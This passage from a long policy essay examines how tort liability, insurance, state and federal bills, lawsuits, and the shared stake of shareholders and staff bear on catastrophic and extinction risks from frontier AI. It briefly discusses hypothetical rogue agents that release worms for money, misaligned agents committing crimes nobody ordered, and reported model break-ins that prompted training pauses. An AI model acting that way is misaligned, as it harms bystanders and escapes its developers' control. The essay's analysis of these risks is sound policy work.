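That last point matters most for misuse and for models that anyone can download. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers never gives up control of it. A court might therefore compare the agent to a tiger that escaped from its owner, and the criminal's worm to dynamite that a customer used to rob a bank.

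### Centerpiece or supplement?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung published their analysis on *Lawfare*, a website about law and national security. Weil replied there three months later. Both sides want developers to be liable for the harm they cause, but they disagree about how far liability can go toward keeping AI safe.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and no award can exceed what a company owns. Liability also deters only people who expect to cause harm, so the developers that rush ahead may be the ones that most underrate their own models' dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until Congress acts and a useful supplement afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry would find it harder to capture judges across the country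 than one federal agency.

Weil replies that liability deals directly with the externality. He agrees that waiting for judges would take too long, and wants legislators to announce strict liability in advance, because developers' behaviour depends on what they expect to pay. He would require overconfident developers to buy insurance, to bring in a more cautious party.

Much of the dispute is about who knows enough to decide how safe a model should be. A regulator has to decide before anything has gone wrong, and usually knows less about the model than the company does. A jury decides after a failure has revealed something about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the expertise, and point out that many leading experts have close ties to the developers. That objection is serious for negligence but much weaker for strict liability, because under strict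 liability the jury doesn't have to decide what reasonable care would have been.

Weil also argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better safety methods, while regulators can require only methods that already exist. He says his opponents concede that only strict liability gives developers this incentive. That overstates their concession, because they think negligence can also push a company beyond the regulations, for example when industry standards are tougher. But a company that meets an existing standard has not invented anything, so most of Weil's argument still holds.

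A stronger objection is that strict liability could stop useful projects. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $300 million, bring $1 billion of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, and cause $500 million of expected harm. Society would gain $800 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million and cancel the project. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits or prizes for valuable work. He is right in principle, because excusing developers from paying for harm helps dangerous projects as well as useful ones. But the government may not manage to subsidize the right projects by roughly the right amounts.

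Weil accepts that even strict liability would miss some harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps its Chinese competitors catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, although its decision added to the danger. A private company also can't be expected to keep out every foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a model. Weil would use direct regulation for problems like these, and his opponents want legislators to strengthen tort law, so the two positions are closer than Weil's title suggests.

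Strict liability seems the better rule for the $50 million worm, at least if the developer controls the model. The disagreement matters more for disasters that no developer could pay for. For those, van der Merwe and colleagues turn to regulation, while Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a larger danger.

### Small fines and unfinished bills

The main state laws on catastrophic AI risk do not make developers compensate anyone. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 with penalties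 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million.

At $10 million a life, 50 deaths are a $500 million loss. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of that loss and one ten-millionth of the loss from a disaster that kills a million people. But the penalties are for breaking planning and disclosure rules, and a company can owe them even if nobody gets hurt.

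These laws may do more by helping victims in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a California developer broke its own published plan, the hospital's lawyers might not have to work out for themselves which precaution it skipped. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less in their plans.

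Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by mid-November 2026, but members had proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. On October 1, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call described Hawley's plan as holding developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so such a rule would widen liability only if victims could still bring their ordinary state claims.

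The criminal part responds to a gap in hacking laws. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that these laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. A prosecutor could easily show that the criminal in the first story meant to break in, but in the agent's story neither the developer nor the user meant to. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

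A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

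Other proposals would restrict victims' lawsuits or states' power to regulate. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, provided the developers disclose enough about how their models work. A year later, Trahan herself joined the Republican Jay Obernolte in a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

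Almost all US tort law is state law, so a federal override could matter a great deal. Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive the House draft, since negligence law does not target AI. But the draft might block the reform Weil wants, a state statute that makes AI developers strictly liable and so gives plaintiffs a stronger claim.

Senators were negotiating a more ambitious bill in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would require developers to design their most advanced products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would help victims prove breach if they could rely on it in state court, but they would be worse off if only the government could enforce it and it displaced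 their own claims. The negotiators had published no text that would settle who could enforce the duty or whether victims would keep their claims. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

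### Suits over deaths, and a suit to stop development

Most of the prominent suits over deaths concern what chatbots said to vulnerable people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. That case is closer to the hospital worm, because the victim was a bystander and was killed by another person's crime.

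States have also begun to sue. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of harming children, partly by giving information to school shooters. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

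In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, though it is not clear that the motion contributed to the pause.

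On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff obtain a court order but not damages. They argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the public.

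Such an order would avoid two of the main weaknesses of damages. It would take effect before a disaster, so the company's ability to pay for one would not matter, and plaintiffs would not have to name a missing precaution. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that the developers know of no reliable way to control their systems. That would be a problem for victims suing for negligence, but here it is a reason to stop development altogether.

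The nonprofits are still unlikely to win. They must show that they have themselves lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is difficult when the main harm they fear lies in the future. They would also need a single state judge willing to halt an entire industry's most valuable work. An order to stop would block models whose benefits far exceed their dangers along with those that should never be released, so it would not make developers weigh the harm they risk against the benefits of a release.

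## Whether insurers can put a price on the worst cases

An insurance premium could be more selective than a court order to stop development, because it puts a yearly price on the danger and lets the developer decide whether to go ahead. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of owing $50 million for a worm like the one that shut down the hospitals. A fair premium is $1 million a year, plus something for the insurer's costs and profit. If more testing would halve the chance, and the insurer can check that the developer has done it, the premium falls by $500,000 a year, so testing that costs $300,000 pays for itself within a year.

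An uninsured developer would save the same $500,000 on average, but in most years it would save nothing, because the worm would probably not have happened anyway. A founder who is sure nothing will go wrong can ignore a rare loss more easily than a bill, and so can a manager who expects to change jobs before any loss occurs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists overconfidence and short-term thinking among the problems insurance might correct, and finds overconfidence common in the AI industry, which has many young start-ups.

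Insurers can offer a sensible price only for risks that meet four conditions. Customers' losses should be largely independent, so that they don't all happen at once. The insurer must be able to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be. It must also be able to pay the largest possible loss. Having insurance should not make customers much more careless. The worst AI risks fail the first three conditions and may well fail the last.

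### Ten thousand customers and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each customer has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will claim in a typical year, and the insurer will pay about $100 million. In about two years out of three, the total will be within $10 million of that amount. The insurer can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve for bad years.

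Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and that a single flaw would make it fail for all of them at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99 percent chance of owing nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion, so it must keep $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them $500 million a year, and each customer's premium rises to about $60,000. Few customers would pay that to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

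Even a weak connection between losses does a lot of damage. Statisticians measure the typical swing in a total by its standard deviation. For n policies with the same risk, it is

s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

where s is the standard deviation for one policy, here about $100,000, and r is the correlation between any two policies. When r is 0, the losses are independent and the swing is $10 million. Now let r be just 0.01, which means that one customer's loss raises the chance of a loss for any other customer from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The swing grows to $100 million, as large as the average bill. Selling more policies would no longer help much, because the swing would grow almost as fast as the premiums.

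When thousands of businesses rely on one developer's model, a single fault could cause losses at many of them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system that checks products on an assembly line. A human inspector might miss one bad unit, but a badly calibrated system can pass a whole defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims that share a cause.

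An insurer that covers an AI developer has all the claims from a catastrophe under one policy. It also can't spread the risk across many developers, because there are only a few leading ones and they train their models in similar ways.

A large insurer could still spread the risk over unrelated hazards. A hurricane in Florida doesn't make an AI accident more likely, so the insurer can cover some of each. Correlation between AI losses limits how much AI cover it sells but doesn't rule out selling any. Spreading risk this way works less well for the largest disasters. One that killed a million people would also bring a very large number of life insurance claims, and it would probably cause a crash in the stocks and bonds that insurers hold to pay them.

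### Setting a price without a record

The loss record for AI contains 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Insurers can use it to begin to price chatbot errors and perhaps the hospital worm, but it includes no disaster on the scale of a million deaths. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI.

Insurers cannot wait for enough data to price rare disasters. To be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5 percent, an insurer would need about 600 years without one, and the danger would have to stay the same throughout. AI changes too quickly even for ordinary pricing. Tracey-Lee Kus, another Aon executive, was quoted in Insurance Times in April 2026 noting that cyber insurers rely on past claims and work in 12-month cycles. A developer may replace its best model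 several times within one cycle.

Insurers sometimes price disasters that have never happened. They can use engineers' estimates or imagined scenarios in place of past claims. In the 1950s American insurers agreed to offer $60 million of cover for a nuclear reactor, with no reactor disasters to learn from. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses case studies of nuclear, terrorism, pandemic and cyber insurance as part of its answer to the objection that nobody can price the risks of frontier AI.

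With AI, such estimates may differ so much that the price is close to arbitrary. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, the fair annual premium is either $2 million or $1 billion. A cautious insurer would charge close to the higher figure, and the developer would probably refuse. If several insurers compete, the one with the lowest estimate wins the customer, and that estimate is likely to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, and here the low premium would also give the developer false reassurance about the danger.

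Insurers can handle losses that are too large by capping what they will pay, as nuclear insurers did in the 1950s. A policy that pays at most $300 million limits the insurer's risk even if the harm could reach trillions. But the premium then reflects only the first $300 million of harm, so a shutdown system that cut a $10 trillion disaster to $1 trillion would not lower it.

### What insurers have sold, and what they now exclude

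Until recently, many businesses had insurance against AI losses without having asked for it. Their ordinary liability, professional and cyber policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses like any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons. It resembles the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were paying for hacks and data breaches they had never priced. They began excluding these losses, then sold separate cyber policies, which became a large market.

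In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, and so would certainly include an agent that writes a computer worm.

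These clauses could spread quickly, since the office's forms underlie roughly 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some insurers have also written their own. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that this exclusion removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, and that AIG and at least three other insurers have filed exclusions too.

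State regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, according to Allen (2026), *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. But approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. Jergler's sources said in July that nobody would know how many insurers were using them until customers renewed their policies, and customers can bargain. Other types of policy may also still cover some AI losses. The law firm Jones Day suggests in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) that if an AI logistics platform failed and disrupted a supply chain, a cyber or property policy might still pay for the lost business.

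Allen describes insurers' retreat as "regulating by withdrawal" and proposes four policies to build a market that would speed up the adoption of AI. Slower adoption is not necessarily bad if it comes from customers paying the true cost of a risky product. But an exclusion doesn't put a price on the risk. A careful developer's customers lose their cover along with a careless developer's, so neither developer gains anything by improving.

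Exclusions may still push some costs back to developers. A hospital whose insurer won't pay for an AI agent's mistakes might ask the developer to promise to cover them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses such promises with no upper limit. But customers will bargain only over losses they would otherwise bear, so these promises don't help strangers harmed by a criminal's worm.

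Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions a product from the start-up Armilla with Lloyd's of London and others from Munich Re, a large German company. Trout adds the start-ups Testudo and Vouch, as well as his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. If AI insurance follows the path of cyber insurance, this market will grow. Semafor reports that insurers lost heavily on cyber policies in the 2010s, then raised premiums, narrowed the cover and built better models of the risk. They could learn from those losses because the losses didn't put them out of business.

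### The developers' own cover

Little is public about the leading developers' insurance. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. In the same article, Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was for a harm that involved no deaths or injuries.

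Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside money from their investors, according to EconoFact. This might make it easier for victims to collect, since the company couldn't spend that money on computing. But the company already had the money, so setting it aside doesn't increase its ability to pay. Self-insurance also means that no outsider examines the risk or charges for it.

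Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm that AI incidents could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, a catastrophic incident could harm customers and the public, and expose Anthropic to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust. The prospectus also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

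A prospectus is not a neutral forecast, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors in this one. But brokers, who earn their living by arranging insurance, have given similar warnings.

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which spread the largest risks around the world. Aon estimated reinsurers' total capital at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. The table compares that and some smaller sums with a disaster that kills a million people.

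| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | up to $300 million | 0.003% |
| The most that commercial insurers could cover, in Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| All reinsurance capital | $715 billion | 7% |

The last row is far more than victims could collect, because the same capital also backs policies on hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else, and reinsurers would not commit all of it to one AI developer. Insurers already have trouble covering much smaller and better understood risks in the same industry. S&P Global expects them to be unable to fully insure the largest data centers, which can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion at a single site.

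Capacity can grow if the business is profitable. Investors could add to it through catastrophe bonds, and governments could cover part of the loss. But even ten times Trout's $20 billion would cover only 2 percent of the loss.

### Criminals, armies and rogue agents

Insurers began excluding some of the worst kinds of misuse long before generative AI. Many US insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, until the government agreed to share the largest losses. Most policies also exclude war, though insurers have had trouble applying that exclusion to computer attacks. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya, which the US government attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers cited the war exclusion and refused to pay its claim of about $1.4 billion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled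 for Merck in 2023. That year Lloyd's began to require clearer exclusions for state-backed attacks.

If a foreign government's hackers used a model to disable a power grid, these exclusions could prevent the victims from claiming on their own insurance. Attacks by ordinary criminals, by contrast, are one of the main things cyber insurance is meant to cover. If the victims of such an attack sued the developer, its liability insurance might also cover the claim. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, but the developer did not intend the crime.

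The older exclusions for war and terrorism fit misalignment badly. They would probably not apply to an agent that releases a worm to make money, because it is not fighting for a state or a political cause. Under a policy that does not mention AI, a company might therefore have a better claim after an attack by a rogue agent than after the same attack by a foreign army. Investigators may struggle to tell the two apart if they can't find out who, if anyone, gave the agent its orders. In US courts the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies.

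The new AI exclusions close this gap because they depend on the technology, not on anyone's motive. They would fairly clearly exclude the rogue agent's worm. The criminal's worm is a less clear case, because the policyholder could argue that the damage arose from the criminal, who might have written the worm without a model. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

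Misuse is also easier to price than misalignment, at least for ordinary crimes. Insurers have years of claims for fraud and ransomware, and can ask how much a better model would help the people who commit them. They have no comparable record of agents that commit crimes nobody wanted. Misaligned agents are also more likely to produce correlated losses, because a flaw in a model is in every copy, while each criminal still has to choose a victim and carry out an attack.

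### Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars hope that insurers will help prevent accidents as well as pay for them, since an insurer loses money when an accident happens. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, became known for sending engineers to inspect its customers' boilers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to a system in which developers choose the private organizations that certify their safety. Those organizations would depend on the developers for business, while an insurer could lose its own capital if it misjudged the risk.

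Insurance also makes policyholders less careful, so inspections have to reduce risk by more than that carelessness adds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls it a "net regulatory effect" when customers end up safer than they would have been without insurance. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, set individual premiums, monitor behaviour, require certain precautions or refuse a claim after gross carelessness. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Nobody in the debate denies that these methods sometimes work.

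The doubters include Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two professors of insurance law. In a 2022 article on the limits of regulation by insurance, which Trout discusses, they point to insurers that failed to control carelessness or to coordinate with one another, and to insurers that set premiums too low in order to win customers. Some insurers helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Hiding information would be especially damaging in AI, where outsiders depend on developers to report what they find in their models.

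An insurer's incentive to prevent a disaster depends heavily on how much it would have to pay. Suppose a team of inspectors costs $5 million a year and would get a developer to adopt a precaution that cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. An insurer that would pay at most $300 million would save only $1.2 million a year in expected claims, so it would not hire them. An insurer that would pay $20 billion would save $80 million a year, so it would. Excluding the disaster from the policy costs almost nothing, so an insurer that doubts its own estimates will usually prefer to do that.

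An insurer also has less reason to fund safety research if its rivals can benefit from it. Developing a good test for dangerous behaviour in AI agents might take years and many expensive specialists. Once a developer has passed the test and become safer, a rival insurer can offer it a lower premium without having paid for the research. Boiler inspectors had an easier job, because they looked for known faults in machines that changed slowly, and explosions were frequent enough that insurers could soon tell whether the inspections worked.

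Trout concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies some reason to avoid faulty products and small accidents. But insurers typically exclude catastrophes. He doesn't expect the market to solve this without help, so he recommends a narrow legal requirement for catastrophe cover. This would encourage a single specialized insurer to form for the few major developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders).

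A single insurer could keep the benefit of its research, and it would not have to cut premiums or relax its standards to beat a rival. In a mutual, which the developers would own, each would have a financial reason to care whether the others were safe, because it would share their losses. But developers who own their insurer may go easy on themselves. Trout has an interest in the growth of this market, but his argument does not depend on insurers being public-spirited.

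Even an excellent mutual insurer would price only the losses it had promised to cover, so its premiums would leave out nearly all of a $10 trillion disaster. No insurer has a financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction.

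## Shared fate: what the company, its investors and its staff stand to lose

Extinction would kill the people who build and run AI systems along with everyone else, and perhaps that alone is enough to make them careful. The argument has four premises:

1. The catastrophe would strike the developers too.
2. They value their own lives highly.
3. They believe the risk is real.
4. Their own restraint would lower it.

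If all this is true, the argument goes, developers will take enough care to protect themselves, and the same care will protect everyone else.

Restraint by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But even if there were only one developer, and holding back would lower the risk, the threat to its own people's lives would not give it enough reason to be careful. Someone who wants to save only their own life will spend less on safety than someone who wants to save eight billion people.

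### Exposure and belief

Human extinction would by definition kill the developers too. A smaller catastrophe might spare them, depending partly on its cause. A disaster that killed a million people would kill one person in 8,000. Suppose an employee values her life at $50 million, meaning she would pay $50,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. If she is in no more danger than anyone else, she would pay only about $31 a year to remove a 0.5 percent yearly chance of such a disaster. Shared fate therefore matters mainly for extinction and disasters close to it.

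The $50 million is an assumption, five times the figure that US policymakers use. It seems reasonable for people with high salaries and valuable shares, since richer people generally pay more for safety.

Belief in the danger varies between companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports on Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was right about his colleagues' beliefs, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human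 extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This suggests that Anthropic has not been left to the optimists, as it might have been if the most worried people had resigned or never joined. Optimists may still be in charge at other companies.

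The first three premises are therefore about as true of Anthropic as of any developer, and Anthropic is still building more powerful models. Marks attributes this to commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in 2026 while they investigated break-ins by their models, so worry about safety or their reputations can slow them at least briefly.

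### What the shareholders would lose

A 1 percent chance of extinction lowers the expected value of a $1.75 trillion company like Anthropic by 1 percent, or $17.5 billion. A 1 percent chance that a better rival puts the company out of business would lower its value by the same amount, though nobody would die. A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the owners' expected loss is about $220 per expected death.

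Owners who cared only about their shares would accept the risk in return for a fairly small gain. If p is the chance of losing everything, the company's value must rise by a fraction

p/(1 − p)

to make up for it. When p is 1 percent, a rise of slightly more than 1 percent is enough. Suppose six months of extra safety work would remove a 1 percent chance of extinction but cost the company 2 percent of its value in lost business. The owners would lose $35 billion to save $17.5 billion, so they would prefer to skip the work.

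The share price might not reflect even the $17.5 billion. An investor who fears that everyone will die next year gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares and buying shares in a company outside AI, because both would be worthless. Widespread fear of extinction might lead people to save less, which would lower the price of every share and bond, but it gives nobody a reason to avoid AI companies in particular. Investors have a much better reason to sell if they fear a scandal that would ruin Anthropic but leave other companies unharmed.

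Funds that own shares in every listed company have more at stake. Those companies are worth well over $100 trillion combined, so a 1 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of more than $1 trillion for shareholders as a group. In principle these funds could press a developer to slow down, but they would have little power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. This structure may also protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry.

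### What Anthropic told its investors

The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to figures Mills cites. One listed risk is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

The prospectus presents safety failures mostly as business problems. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning that models could improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, leading to safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to the business. These are sensible warnings to give shareholders about an accident the company might survive, but reputational harm would not matter after human extinction.

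Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The key sentence mentions concerns raised by people inside and outside the company and presents the danger as conditional on poor safeguards. A potential shareholder would not learn from it that the chief executive had put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. Anthropic has a reason to word this cautiously, since investors might pay less for a company that promised to give up profits.

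Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". His examples of harms that the prospectus leaves out include a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagging a person and a Polish doctor losing skills by relying too much on AI.

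Most of his examples concern harms that have already happened, some of them not Anthropic's doing, but the criticism applies even more strongly to extinction. It is a little unfair as a complaint about the prospectus, which exists to protect the people buying the shares, but it shows why pressure from investors can't replace a liability rule. Even a perfectly honest prospectus, read by rational investors, would include the $17.5 billion and leave out nearly all the rest. A Public Risk Statement would make the rest easier to see but would not make Anthropic pay for it.

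Anthropic has some freedom to act on more than its shareholders' losses. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore turn down profitable risks, but they aren't forced to, because under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they strike the balance. Mills also notes that the company admits its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that this could conflict with its safety practices.

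### What the staff would lose

Suppose the developer has 5,000 staff who each value their own life at $50 million. Each would pay $500,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death, or $2.5 billion in total. Now suppose the world's eight billion people value their lives at an average of $1 million, well below the US figure because most people are much poorer than Americans. They would pay an average of $10,000 each to remove the same risk, or $80 trillion in total.

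| Who bears the 1 percent risk | Assumed value at stake | Worth of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff | $50 million each | $2.5 billion |
| Shareholders | $1.75 trillion in total | $17.5 billion |
| Eight billion people | $1 million each | $80 trillion |

Together, the staff and shareholders would pay $20 billion to remove the risk, which is 1/4,000 of what removing it is worth to the world. These figures are based on assumptions, and many people could not find $10,000, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

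The decision might rest with a few very rich people who value their lives at far more than $50 million. But even if each of Anthropic's seven founders would give up $1 billion to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which implies a value of $100 billion per life, that adds only $7 billion.

It is also unclear how the staff's fear would become a cost to the company. Roofers can demand extra pay for a dangerous job because they could avoid the danger by taking a safer one. An AI researcher who resigns, as Coxon did, still faces the same risk of extinction, so the company does not need to pay its staff more for bearing it. Staff can still protest or refuse to work. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But the $2.5 billion measures how much staff would want the risk removed, not how much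 pressure they would apply.

Still, the courts would charge nothing for extinction, whereas $20 billion would be enough to make a selfish developer take the cheaper precautions. The staff and shareholders would be willing to pay up to $2 billion for a safety test that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Shared fate works well in aviation for a similar reason. Careful flying takes so little effort that a pilot with 200 passengers would do it just to protect his own life.

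In Weil's example from the beginning, a company could remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by waiting six months. On the same assumptions, removing that risk is worth $2 million to its staff and shareholders and $8 billion to the world. Waiting would cost a developer far more than $2 million, since even a slight loss of business over six months would exceed that amount for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

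### What selfish people would pay together

Self-interest could justify a very large effort if everyone had to act together. The economist Charles Jones makes this case in a working paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when the US gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year.

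How much is worth spending also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between ordinary consumption and safety, and the best share for safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = e × d × v

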